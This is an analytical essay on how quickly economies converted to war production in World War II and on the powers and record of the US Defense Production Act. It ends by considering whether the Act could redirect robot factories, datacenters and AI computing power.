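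Humanoids are also at an early stage of development, as tanks were in 1940. For example, manufacturers have not settled how dexterous the hands should be. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and Epoch AI estimates that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers a robot needs. A factory tooled for simple grippers might have to change much of its equipment and find new suppliers to make them.

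Kokotajlo and colleagues expect simulation to reduce the testing that new robots need. The robot factories that already exist in the scenario by 2027 would also make its conversion easier than the first tank program. To suggest what better management can achieve, they cite, with great caution, a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a giant datacenter in about a tenth of the usual time. Even if the claim is accurate, a datacenter is mostly purchased equipment that workers install once, while a robot factory must still make thousands of good robots after its equipment is installed.

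Wanek doubts that converted lines alone could make many of today's advanced weapons. He recommends that these lines start with simpler goods, such as wheeled vehicles and commercial drones, and make parts for more complicated weapons. Hacker adds that the United States entered the Second World War with the world's largest reserve of commercial factories available for conversion, and that China is now the stronger manufacturer by many measures.

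Rapid improvement in robot design could slow production. If AI produced a much better robot every month, a factory that adopted each one immediately would have to keep retooling. Ford's block system would avoid this, but the government would have to accept many robots that were already obsolete. These might still be good enough for lifting, carrying and simple assembly, so a government that wanted a million robots quickly would probably do best to choose an adequate design and keep it for several months.

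## Germany, the Soviet Union and Britain: did dictatorships mobilize faster?

The wartime record only partly supports the idea that dictatorships get from decision to output faster than democracies because they can seize plants, ration food and assign workers without waiting for a legislature or a court. The Soviet Union mobilized quickly under extreme pressure, but German munitions output did not grow from 1940 to 1941, and Britain overtook Germany with a smaller economy. Unlike Germany, the Soviet Union also settled on a small number of adequate designs and kept to them. In January 1944 German factories were making 42 types of aircraft, more than twice as many as Soviet factories made that year.

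### Four economies compared

The war shares below come from *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998), which compares six great powers. The munitions figures are estimates that Raymond Goldsmith, an economist at the War Production Board, published in 1946, as reproduced in *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988). They are in billions of dollars at 1944 American prices. They cover only combat munitions, so the American totals are lower than the Board's own.

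| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, war share | 40% | 52% | 63% | 70% | – |
| Germany, munitions | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Soviet Union, war share | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Soviet Union, munitions | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
| Britain, war share | 44% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 53% |
| Britain, munitions | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| United States, war share | 2% | 11% | 32% | 43% | 45% |
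| United States, munitions | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |

The British shares are at current prices and the others at constant prices, which probably makes little difference. Germany's war share rose by 12 percentage points between 1940 and 1941, but munitions production did not increase, partly because much of the money paid for soldiers.

Harrison also gives each country's largest two-year rise in war share. The Soviet Union's was the largest, partly because its total output fell. The last column below, a rough calculation from his war shares and GDP figures, compares the increase in war spending with the size of the economy at the start.

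| Country | Years | Rise in war share, percentage points | Extra war spending, percent of starting GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1940–42 | 44 | 23 |
| Japan | 1942–44 | 43 | 40 |
| Britain | 1939–41 | 38 | 49 |
| United States | 1941–43 | 31–32 | 44 |
| Germany | 1939–41 | 29 | 33 |
| Italy | 1939–41 | 15 | 14 |

Soviet GDP fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942, mainly because Germany overran so much of the country. If GDP had stayed at its 1940 level, 1942 war spending would have been 40 percent of GDP instead of 61. The shrinking economy thus accounted for roughly half the rise in war spending's share of GDP. Kazenkov, Popov and Ermakov similarly argue in *That is why Mark Harrison is “right and wrong”* that economic circumstances affected the scale of mobilization more than the political system did.

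The two democracies added the most war spending relative to their size, but they had two advantages that the Soviet Union lacked. Nobody had invaded them, and both had unemployed workers when they began.

A third measure is the steepness of the build-up. Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, fitted an S-shaped curve to each country's war output before its peak:

*y* = *k* / (1 + *e*^(*a* + *bt*))

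Here *y* is output, *t* is time in years, *k* is the ceiling that output approaches, *a* shifts the curve earlier or later, and *b* is negative and sets its steepness. Output takes 4.4 / |*b*| years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling. With Harrison's estimates of *b*, that is 29 months for the United States, 40 for the Soviet Union and 52 for Britain. German output rose too gradually to fit the pattern, so the best-fitting curve has an implausible ceiling, 569 times the country's actual peak.

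A steep curve can also result from starting late. Harrison's estimate for Britain in the First World War implies 34 months, although Britain was much less prepared in 1914 than in 1939. Early rearmament makes the curve flatter, even though it gives a country more weapons when the war begins. The German result is harder to explain this way, because the Soviet Union had also rearmed early.

### Why German output rose late

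For decades, many historians believed that Hitler had limited arms production on purpose. In this account, Germany planned a series of short wars, or Blitzkriege, that it could win with modest stocks of weapons and little sacrifice by civilians. The army's failure near Moscow in December 1941 ended that plan. Albert Speer became armaments minister two months later, reorganized industry and achieved a "miracle", more than tripling arms output by July 1944.

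The historian Richard Overy showed that Germany had tried to mobilize much earlier. As Harrison summarizes Overy's findings, the government held down civilian consumption from 1939 to 1941, put major resources into weapons and demanded rapid growth in output, but did not get it. Employment in the aircraft industry rose by 50 percent, but production of finished aircraft rose by only 15 percent. Output per worker in munitions fell by about a quarter between 1939 and 1941.

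Much of Germany's early spending went into capacity that would take years to yield results. The Four-Year Plan of 1936 aimed to replace imported iron ore, oil and rubber with domestic ore and synthetic products. These projects took 60 percent of German industrial investment from 1937 to 1939, or 70 percent if aircraft and shipbuilding are included. Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) also rejects the idea that Germany deliberately limited its war economy. It emphasizes shortages of steel, coal, labor and foreign currency, which forced the government to choose between programs.

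The government was also badly organized. In August 1939, the military high command complained that mobilization plans were complete only for steel, chemicals and synthetic oil. Most of manufacturing had none. According to Harrison, Hermann Göring ran aircraft production, another minister ran the civilian economy and a general handled army procurement. Nobody below Hitler could settle disputes among them, and even Speer never gained control of labor.

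The armed forces made matters worse by asking for many specialized weapons and frequent improvements. At one point the army had 151 makes of truck. Skilled craftsmen finished weapons to a high standard, which often reduced output. In 1944, Speer finally cut the number of artillery types from 26 to 8, tanks and armored vehicles from 18 to 7 and aircraft from 42 to 5. These cuts came only months before output peaked, so they can explain little of the growth since 1942.

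### The audits behind the "armament miracle"

*Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) tested Speer's reputation against annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the German aircraft industry.

They first found several problems with the output index that Speer's ministry had prepared:

- It started from January and February 1942, when output was unusually low.
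- It left out the growth between 1938 and 1940.
- It included weapons made in occupied countries.
- It counted repaired aircraft as well as new ones.

The audits showed that labor productivity had grown fastest before Speer took office. Value added per worker in the seven firms rose by 17.3 percent in both 1938 and 1939, 9.2 percent in 1940 and 6 percent in 1941. It then rose by only 3.5 percent in 1942 and 3.7 percent in 1943.

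The Ju 88 bomber shows where the early gains came from. In 1938, the aviation ministry chose it as a main weapon and put a group of firms to work on it, with the aircraft maker Junkers in charge of the design, supplies and workers. In 1937, the ministry had replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed prices, which let firms keep part of what they saved. A Ju 88 took 100,000 hours of labor to build in October 1939. By August 1941, three of the firms needed an average of 15,317 hours, and in 1943 Junkers got down to about 7,000.

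Individual workers probably did not do most of this learning, because Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its employees every year and about 40 percent of the workforce was newly hired. Budraß and colleagues conclude that managers learned to organize production better, with assembly lines, interchangeable parts and a finer division of labor. At one firm, Siebel, the number of workers needed for the final assembly of a bomber fell from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943. AI managers might be able to shorten this kind of learning.

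After 1941, output grew mainly because the firms had more machines and workers and used them for longer hours. The firms had built more plant than they could staff, and the army kept drafting their employees. They replaced the drafted employees with foreign workers and prisoners, many of whom were forced to work. At the Heinkel aircraft plant in Oranienburg, concentration camp prisoners rose from 11 percent of manual workers in September 1942 to 53 percent in March 1944. According to Harrison, the number of foreign workers and prisoners of war in German war production rose from half a million in 1941 to 3.5 million in 1944, when they made up about a third of the workforce.

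Government orders to switch aircraft could also erase the productivity a factory had gained through experience. Heinkel's plant built one type of bomber, then wings for the Ju 88, then another type of bomber and finally a fighter, and its productivity fell as it switched. In mid-1943, the aviation ministry told Henschel, one of the most efficient Ju 88 producers, to prepare to build a heavy fighter. The ministry withdrew the order when the conversion was almost finished, so Henschel had to restart its Ju 88 line. The government cancelled the Ju 88 in 1944.

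Aircraft were only about 40 percent of German armaments, so the audits could not show what had happened in other industries. *Fixed-price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2009) again found steadier growth in aircraft production than the official index shows. In *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, Scherner and Streb (2016) revised the figures for the armaments industry as a whole. They found no break in 1942 and attribute the "miracle" to manipulation by Speer and his statisticians.

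German output still rose most after 1942. The most likely explanation is that earlier investments were finally yielding weapons, firms had found more labor, and managers had learned to use both. Speer's reforms may have helped output recover from its stagnation in 1941, but Harrison finds that output mostly returned to its 1939–40 trend. The Ju 88 took about four years to go from selection to high output, under a government that could give almost any order.

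### Moving Soviet industry east

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941. Two days later, Soviet leaders created an Evacuation Council to decide which plants to move, where to send them and how to find the trains. Workers took machines off their foundations, loaded them onto railcars and often traveled east with them. By the end of the year they had moved about 1,500 large plants, mainly to the Volga region, the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia.

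According to Harrison, local managers and officials carried out much of the evacuation without permission from Moscow. They also began converting civilian plants to war production in the first days of the war, when the leadership was giving little direction, by following prewar plans. Stalin put individual members of his war cabinet in charge of tanks, aircraft, weapons and railways, and let them rule by decree.

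The move severely disrupted production. Nikolai Voznesensky, the wartime head of planning, later wrote that industrial output fell by more than half between June and November 1941. Soviet official histories usually give six to eight weeks as the time a plant needed to resume some production after it arrived, sometimes in an unfinished building. Reaching full output took longer. Some plants stood idle after the move because they had no workers or materials.

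Even so, weapons output rose. Harrison gives production figures for the second half of 1941 and later figures for the whole year, so subtracting the first from the second gives a rough estimate for the first half.

| Soviet output per month | First half of 1941 | Second half of 1941 | 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 300 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 700 | 1,370 | 1,810 |

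Half-year averages don't capture the worst months, when many plants were being moved by train. They do show that the Soviet Union sacrificed almost everything else to protect weapons production. By the end of 1941, disorder in steel, coal, electricity and transport threatened to stop the arms factories too. The government did not restore a working balance until late 1942, under a new central office that set priorities for the whole economy.

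Soviet war production was within 5 percent of its peak by the last quarter of 1942, according to Harrison. Germany came close to its peak about 18 months later. In 1942 the Soviet Union made four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns as Germany and nearly twice as many combat aircraft, although its industry was less productive and Germany occupied some of its main industrial regions.

### How the Soviet Union recovered in 1942

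The Soviet government could send evacuated machines to heavy industrial sites it had built far from the western border during the 1930s, including the steelworks at Magnitogorsk and the tractor plant at Chelyabinsk. The capital stock in Soviet metallurgy and machine-building grew more than eightfold between 1928 and 1940. Civilian factories had also made weapons parts before the war, which gave them experience that many American car plants lacked. Three giant plants in the east built two-thirds of the country's wartime tanks.

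Standardized designs helped these plants produce in volume. Harrison counts 34 factories that built nearly 143,000 aircraft in 23 models from 1941 to 1945. Eight of the factories built 77 percent of the aircraft. The armed forces wanted sturdy weapons that conscripts could use, and accepted less variety and fewer improvements in return. Value added per worker in engineering and metalworking was two and a half times as high in 1942 as in 1940, partly because people worked longer hours.

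Dictatorship cannot explain why the Soviet Union preferred standard designs, since Germany was a dictatorship too. Both countries had bureaucracies that let military chiefs decide what to buy. Soviet chiefs gave up variety for quantity, while German chiefs kept variety until 1944. Harrison also points to the destruction of Russia's craft industries under Stalin, which left fewer skilled workers to resist mass production. That destruction did depend on coercion, but most of it took place a decade before the war.

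Coercion mattered more directly for food and consumption. Stalin had forced peasants onto collective farms, and in wartime the state could take their crops even when it had few goods to give in exchange. Harrison's war shares imply that the output left for civilians and investment fell by about two-thirds between 1940 and 1942. Some of this fall came from the loss of territory where more than a third of the prewar population had lived, but people in the remaining territory also became much poorer. Even before the war, they had eaten less well than Germans.

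The government closely controlled industrial workers and punished absence, but few of the new workers in arms plants were prisoners. Of the 853,000 people mobilized into the defense industry in 1942, 68,000 were forced laborers. More prisoners worked in construction, logging and mining.

Lend-Lease became most important after the recovery. Harrison estimates Soviet net imports at 9 percent of national income in 1942 and 17 to 18 percent in 1943 and 1944. Aid already mattered in some areas in 1942, when foreign tanks made up as much as a fifth of the Soviet supply. Later, American trucks and food let the army advance quickly and Soviet industry concentrate on weapons. Harrison doubts that the country could have sustained the domestic effort of 1942 for more than a year without easing the burden.

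### Britain before and after 1939

Britain mobilized slowly in the First World War. The government introduced controls one at a time and did not ration food nationally until 1918. Officials used that experience to draft plans in the 1930s (Broadberry and Howlett 2014, *Lessons Learned?*). In March 1938 the government dropped the principle that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade. Parliament passed an emergency powers law on August 24, 1939, ten days before Britain declared war, and by then 50 million ration books were ready.

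*Lessons Learned?* (Broadberry and Howlett, 2016), the published version of that paper, concludes that faster and more complete controls improved the speed and scale of mobilization. Britain also had "shadow factories", government-funded plants that civilian firms ran as reserve capacity for weapons. Britain's democratic government could act quickly in 1939 because it had settled many of the details in advance.

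British factories made 2,828 aircraft in 1938 and more than 20,000 in 1941. The average aircraft also became heavier, so total airframe weight rose almost ninefold in three years, doubling about once a year. Annual production grew more slowly after that, to 26,461 aircraft in 1944, but heavy bombers raised the average weight by another 80 percent.

Lord Beaverbrook, whom Winston Churchill put in charge of aircraft production in 1940, received much of the credit for its early growth. He disliked committees and had great freedom to demand resources. Harrison reports evidence that the plants and designs Beaverbrook inherited, along with the shock of France's defeat, may have mattered more. Beaverbrook's methods may also have taken supplies from other programs. Outside aircraft production, British ministers mostly ran the war economy through committees, which allocated steel, shipping and labor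 according to common priorities.

Mobilization was hard on civilians in Britain too. Consumption fell from 78.8 percent of GDP in 1938 to 51.9 percent in 1943, according to Broadberry and Howlett. The standard rate of income tax doubled to 50 percent, and the tax on excess profits reached 100 percent in 1940. *Manpower*, a chapter of the official British history, describes the war effort as close to the limit of what the economy could sustain. In March 1941 Churchill capped the size of the army at two million, because more soldiers would have left too few workers to equip them.

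Britain depended on supplies from abroad. It imported more than 33,000 American machine tools in 1940 and had exhausted its hard currency reserves by early 1941, just before Lend-Lease began. By 1944, almost 40 percent of its armaments came from overseas. A country that could not import so much would have had to keep more people in farming and export industries, or build fewer weapons.

### Regime type and its rivals

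Even with dictatorial powers, Stalin needed about 18 months after the invasion to coordinate the war economy. According to Harrison, the United States took the same time to sort out its war agencies. Britain had a head start because it had planned for controls before the war, and Germany never fully centralized its economy. The legal power to give orders therefore did little to ensure that those orders were coordinated.

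Dictatorship better explains how much hardship the Soviet state could impose without collapsing. Russia had broken down in the First World War when peasants withheld food from the cities, and China's economy disintegrated after Japan invaded in 1937. The Soviet Union was also poor and under massive attack, but it kept its army and arms plants supplied. Harrison's lecture slides, *World War II* (2019), show that Soviet military spending rose far more in the first year of war than the country's income level would predict. He concludes that it helped to have either a wealthy market economy or totalitarian control combined with indifference to the cost.

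Prior investment explains how quickly weapons arrived better than type of government does. Soviet plants in the east, British aircraft factories and the German Ju 88 program all began before the war, and each took years to reach high output. Germany invested as early as the others but at first got less output from it, so design policy and management also mattered.

The threat of defeat made it easier for governments to demand sacrifices. Among 17 countries in Harrison's comparison, those near the fighting put a larger share of their people into the armed forces than distant countries with similar incomes. But a nearby threat could not make up for shortages of fuel and materials. Italy was a dictatorship close to the fighting, yet it never devoted more than 23 percent of its national income to the war, which Harrison attributes largely to the loss of imports. Japan had strict central controls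 but devoted only 43 percent of its national income to the war in 1943. That share reached 76 percent a year later, shortly before the economy collapsed.

Four countries are too few to separate these causes. The Soviet Union was a communist dictatorship, but it was also under invasion, had spent a decade building heavy industry and was nearly self-sufficient in raw materials. The United States was a democracy with idle workers, factories safe from attack and the world's largest economy. No rich dictatorship in the sample had both secure imports and safe factories, so the war is not a close precedent for how quickly China could use its command powers today.

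## The Defense Production Act: powers and results since 1950

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main law an American president would use to direct industry in an emergency without waiting for new legislation. Presidents have used it in wars, after hurricanes and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government can use the Act to move its orders to the front of a supplier's line within weeks. Building new capacity under it has usually taken months or years and has depended on money Congress provided separately.

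### What the Act lets a president do

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. It modeled the Act on two war powers laws from 1941 and 1942 (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Three of the Act's original seven titles are still in force.

Under Title I, which covers priorities and allocations, the president can require a company to accept a defense contract and perform it before its other work. Today's system has only two ratings, DX and DO. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before unrated orders. Senior defense officials reserve DX for a short list of programs, which helps prevent a repeat of 1942, when so many orders were rated A-1 that the rating became nearly useless. The Defense Department rates roughly 300,000 orders a year, most of them routine. A supplier normally has 15 working days to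 accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order.

A missile manufacturer can't put an airline's order ahead of a rated order from the Army. But the regulations let a supplier refuse a rated order for something it does not make, so a car company could turn down an order for robots. A president could try to change that rule, because the statute covers "any person he finds to be capable" of doing the work.

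Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" (quoted in Levin, 2025, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*). Through an allocation, the government can reserve part of a company's output or tell the company how to use it, even without placing an order.

Title III lets the government fund production capacity by lending money, guaranteeing loans, subsidizing production, promising to buy future output or installing its own equipment in private plants. Before most purchases and subsidies, the president must determine that the product is essential to defense and that industry would not otherwise supply it in time. If spending on one shortage exceeds $50 million, Congress must authorize it and the government must wait 30 days after notifying the responsible committees. The president can waive these requirements in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortage.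 Presidents use this waiver fairly regularly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Title VII contains powers that support the other two titles. The president can demand information from companies, recruit a reserve of executives for emergencies and arrange voluntary agreements among competitors. Companies that follow such an agreement get a defense against antitrust and contract claims. In August 2025, for example, the Energy Department used a voluntary agreement to form a consortium of nuclear fuel companies.

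### What it leaves out

Four titles of the 1950 Act also allowed the president to requisition property, control prices and wages, settle some labor disputes and restrict credit. Congress let them lapse in 1953.

Requisition had already proved hard to use. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He did not use the Act's requisition title, because his lawyers considered its procedure too slow. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure less than two months later, and the strike went ahead. Truman's legal position was weak partly because he had not followed the procedure Congress had provided.

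The Act does not waive environmental or zoning law, so projects funded under it still need permits. In December 2022 the Defense Department awarded Perpetua Resources $24.8 million under Title III for its Stibnite gold and antimony project in Idaho, largely for the environmental and engineering studies needed to get permits. Perpetua received the last major federal permit in May 2025 and expected to begin production around 2028.

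The president cannot use the Defense Production Act to assign workers to factories, because Title I excludes contracts of employment. Funding for training can help, but machinists take time to train.

The Act also provides no money itself. It only authorizes Congress to appropriate $133 million a year. Congress put about $952 million into the Act's main fund from fiscal 2010 through 2019, according to Levin. Since fiscal 2020 it has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for all activities under the Act, including $10 billion in a single pandemic law.

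### From order to output

The table gives five cases on a common scale. The dates for masks and magnets are the planned ones.

| Case | Decision | Result | Time | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum | Late 1950 | Annual output doubles by 1954 | About 4 years | Smelters and experienced producers |
| Armored vehicles | May 2007 | More than 1,000 a month by December 2007 | 7 months | Designs, contracts and some production |
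| Ventilators | March 2020 | 30,000 delivered by the end of August | 5 months | A proven design and a usable plant |
| Masks from new lines | May 2020 | First extra output in October 2020 | 5 months | The product and its manufacturing process |
| Rare earth magnets | July 2025 | New plant starts up in 2028 | About 3 years | A mine and a smaller magnet plant |

Manufacturers moved fastest when they already had a design and a building. Masks were simple enough that a company could add whole production lines in months, while metals and magnets needed large new plants.

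### The Korean War expansion

The Truman administration used the Act to run a smaller version of the Second World War system. In December 1950 Truman put Charles Wilson, the War Production Board's former head of scheduling, in charge of mobilization. Officials brought back the Controlled Materials Plan in July 1951, 13 months after the Korean War began. That was six months sooner than in the Second World War, when the plan became compulsory 19 months after Pearl Harbor. Officials could reuse the old forms and procedures, and many of them had worked with the plan before.

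Factories took longer to increase output. American plants made about 2,700 military aircraft in 1950 and about 9,000 in 1953. Aluminum production rose from about 650,000 metric tons in 1950 to 1.3 million in 1954, after the government promised to buy what the producers could not sell. The country did not have idle plants and millions of unemployed workers to draw on, as it did in 1940.

It is unclear how much of the aluminum expansion the Act caused. Companies also got a five-year tax write-off for new defense plants, as in 1940, and civilian demand was growing. The purchase guarantees probably brought the expansion forward by protecting companies against a postwar fall in demand like the one in 1945.

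Titanium is a clearer case. It had almost no civilian market in 1950, when American plants made less than 100 tons. Government contracts and purchases helped raise output to more than 5,000 tons by 1954. This growth was extremely fast, but it started from a tiny base, and titanium output in 1954 was still only about 0.4 percent of aluminum output by weight.

Use of the Act declined after the Korean War. Levin finds no sign that any president invoked Title III from the late 1960s until the mid-1980s. The Defense Department had four active Title III projects in 1994 and 56 in 2024.

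### Armored vehicles for Iraq

Mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs, have V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts from below. Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 of them in February 2005. Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not make them the department's top purchasing priority until May 2007, and the program received a DX rating the next month. Manufacturers raised monthly output from fewer than 100 vehicles in June to more than 1,000 in December.

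Leaders took 27 months to act on the request, while industry took about seven months to reach high output. The government could have issued a priority rating under the Act at any time in those 27 months. Disagreement within the military over whether the vehicles were worth buying caused the delay.

The DX rating helped MRAP manufacturers get armor steel, tires and axles ahead of other customers. But the manufacturers shared the same rating, so it did not determine which of them should receive scarce steel first. The Defense Department also paid to expand tire production and relaxed a restriction on foreign armor steel. Congress provided more than $40 billion for the program. With that much money and designs already available, production would have risen quickly even without the rating, though probably with more interruptions.

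### Ventilators, masks and vaccines in 2020

The ventilator contract with General Motors is the best-known recent use of Title I. GM had no experience with ventilators. Its partner, Ventec, had a proven design but was making only a few hundred a month.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 20 | GM and Ventec announce that they are working together |
| March 27 | President Trump directs the health department to use Title I to make GM accept an order |
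| April 8 | The department signs a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators |
| Mid-April | GM's plant in Kokomo, Indiana, delivers its first ventilators |
| End of April | About 600 shipped |
| June 1 | 6,132 due under the contract |
| End of August | All 30,000 delivered |

To meet that schedule, GM had to average about 8,000 ventilators a month from June through August. GM converted quickly, making its first deliveries three weeks after the presidential order and reaching a high production rate within about three months. The product was small, the original designer helped throughout, and GM used an existing electronics plant.

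The two companies had announced the project a week before Trump's order, so the Act did not start it. The rated contract may have helped them get parts that other manufacturers also wanted. The price, about $16,300 per ventilator, would have made the order attractive even without the Act. Most of the ventilators arrived too late for the first wave of patients in April.

By the time the government invoked the Act against 3M in April 2020, the company had already doubled its worldwide output of N95 masks, partly by restarting equipment it kept for emergencies. In May the Defense Department gave 3M $126 million to make 26 million more masks a month starting in October. The company might not have risked building that capacity alone, since demand for masks usually falls after an epidemic.

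Priority ratings also helped vaccine manufacturers get filters, bags and factory time, but sometimes delayed other medicines. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of its eye disease drug Tepezza because its contractor had to make vaccines first. That was probably a reasonable trade-off for an urgent vaccine, but it shows how a rating can speed up one product without increasing total output.

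The government had trouble administering the Act in 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which coordinated much of the pandemic response, acknowledged that it may have had too few trained staff, and some members of Congress thought it was the wrong agency to do the work. In 2009 Congress created an interagency committee for the Act and told the president to appoint an executive director, but according to the Congressional Research Service, no president has done so. AI could help with much of the work of administering the Act, such as checking requests, tracing suppliers and finding conflicts between orders.

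### Minerals, munitions and energy

Since 2022, presidents have used Title III more often to build capacity. In April 2023 the Defense Department awarded Aerojet Rocketdyne $215.6 million to expand its rocket motor plants, using money Congress had approved after Russia invaded Ukraine. In July 2025 the department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, which was set to make the department its largest shareholder. The department also guaranteed the company a minimum price and committed to buy magnets from a plant due to start up in 2028.

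MP Materials already had a mine and a smaller magnet plant, so it might have expanded anyway. But China dominates the market and can push prices below the cost of American production. The minimum price probably did more than the stock purchase to make a large new plant worth building.

A war with Iran used up many American missiles in 2026. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) names interceptors as a critical shortage. On June 11, Trump found in a memorandum that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The Act requires this finding before a president can arrange voluntary agreements with industry. These agreements let manufacturers coordinate with less antitrust risk, but they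 do not order or pay for missiles.

Most of the money for new missiles comes from outside the Act. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal 2027, more than twice what Congress is known to have appropriated since fiscal 2020. Of the request, $5.6 billion was for missile and munitions production, while the Senate's defense spending bill includes $47.2 billion for munitions, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If missile output rises over the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much the Act contributed. The committee also expects money to work slowly. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it calls for steady annual increases and doubts that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will produce results.

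Trump has also used the Act for energy. In April 2026 he determined that natural gas pipelines, processing and storage were essential to national defense. In September he let the Interior and Energy departments independently use some of the Act's energy powers (*Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments*, 2026). A month later he announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Experts doubted that this would raise output and lower fuel prices (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*).

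The act defines national defense broadly enough to include energy production, which lets a president act quickly but also makes it easier to spend the act's funds on political goals. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes support for a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. In a mobilization after AGI, companies would have a strong incentive to present their projects as essential to the race with China.

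### An authority that keeps expiring

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has reauthorized it at least 53 times, often for short periods. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a gap that included the entire Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush kept military priority ratings going under other laws, and Congress later restored the Act retroactively.

The Act lapsed again on September 30, 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's notice to contractors, said the most widespread effect was probably the loss of authority for priority ratings. Congress restored the Act that November, with an expiration date of September 30, 2026.

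A longer extension had broad support in the House. In April 2026 the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41–0 for the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the authority to September 30, 2031. The bill would also change how a president could use it:

- Title I would require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so this would be only a modest limit.
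- Officials could spend up to $100 million on a shortage before notifying Congress, twice the present threshold. Larger purchases and subsidies would no longer need an act of Congress, but the president would lose the power to waive the remaining requirements.
- The government could not use the Act to acquire 15 percent or more of a company's shares.
- The president could waive "relevant regulations" to speed up permits for infrastructure that produces critical technologies or minerals.

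The last change would give the Act a permitting waiver for the first time. Under the version in Davidson's (2026) *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, the president could use the waiver only alongside Title III's financial powers. The text mentions regulations but not statutes, so opponents could argue that it leaves the underlying environmental laws in force. The waiver also would not override state or local zoning.

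Congress did not pass the bill before the September deadline. Instead, Trump signed a stopgap spending law on September 2, 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The law moved the Act's expiration to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate text (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

The same stopgap law restricts the production that the Act is supposed to encourage. Until December 11, the Defense Department may not use its funds to start making items it had not previously funded, or to raise production rates beyond what its fiscal 2026 money can sustain, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Senate passed the law 90–6 and the House 370–48 while the country was trying to rebuild its missile stocks. Congress can therefore grant emergency authority and permission to spend at different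 times, even when both parties support more production.

As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire on December 11. The annual defense bill could extend it. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists a reauthorization among the amendments the House adopted by voice vote. According to E&E News' *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*, the House passed the full bill 216–212 and still had to reach a compromise with the Senate.

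### AI companies, datacenters and power equipment

The government first applied the Act to AI in October 2023, when President Biden used its power to collect information to order companies to report their largest training runs and computing clusters. The reports could have shown the government where computing power was, but the order did not redirect any of it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

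In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened a much stronger use of the Act. According to a public statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the department said it might invoke the Act to make the company remove limits on military use of its AI. The department did not act on the threat at the time, so no court decided whether Title I would allow it. The government could argue that Anthropic already sold similar services and only had to put the military first. The company could reply that a model without its usual limits was a different product, which the regulations would let it refuse to supply.

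The Modernization Act mentions AI only briefly. Under the Act, a new subcommittee would study how emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors, affect national defense. The bill proposes no special power over datacenters.

In June 2022 Biden determined that transformers and other grid components were essential to national defense. This allowed Title III support for them but provided no money. The Energy Department's first awards under that year's clean energy determinations went to heat pump makers.

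Title I could get turbines to a favored datacenter sooner. Suppose a factory makes 100 turbines a year and has four years of orders. A rated order for 20 turbines could take the next 2.4 months of production instead of waiting four years. Every other customer would then wait 2.4 months longer, because the factory would still make 100 turbines a year. Berg and Ho's plan for a national AI project depends on this kind of reordering, which works well for one project but not for an entire economy trying to expand at once.

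### Could a president seize computing power?

In *AI 2027*, the president uses the Act to shift computing power from five trailing companies to OpenBrain. The current law gives a president several ways to do part of this, but none clearly allows the government to take the datacenters.

The easiest option would be a rated contract. The Defense Department could hire OpenBrain for a defense program, then let it place rated orders for computing time with the other companies. Companies that sell cloud services would probably have to serve OpenBrain before their other customers, at the prices they normally charge. The Act protects companies from damages if they break other contracts to comply. A company that used all its datacenters for its own AI could argue that it may refuse the order because it does not sell computing time.

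Allocation would be more forceful. The act's wording is broad enough to support a serious legal argument that the president could order datacenter owners to reserve capacity for OpenBrain, since computing time is plausibly a service and a datacenter is plausibly a facility. If the order controlled general distribution in the civilian market, the president would also have to find that the material was scarce and essential, and that defense needs could not otherwise be met without serious disruption. A shortage of AI chips might satisfy that test.

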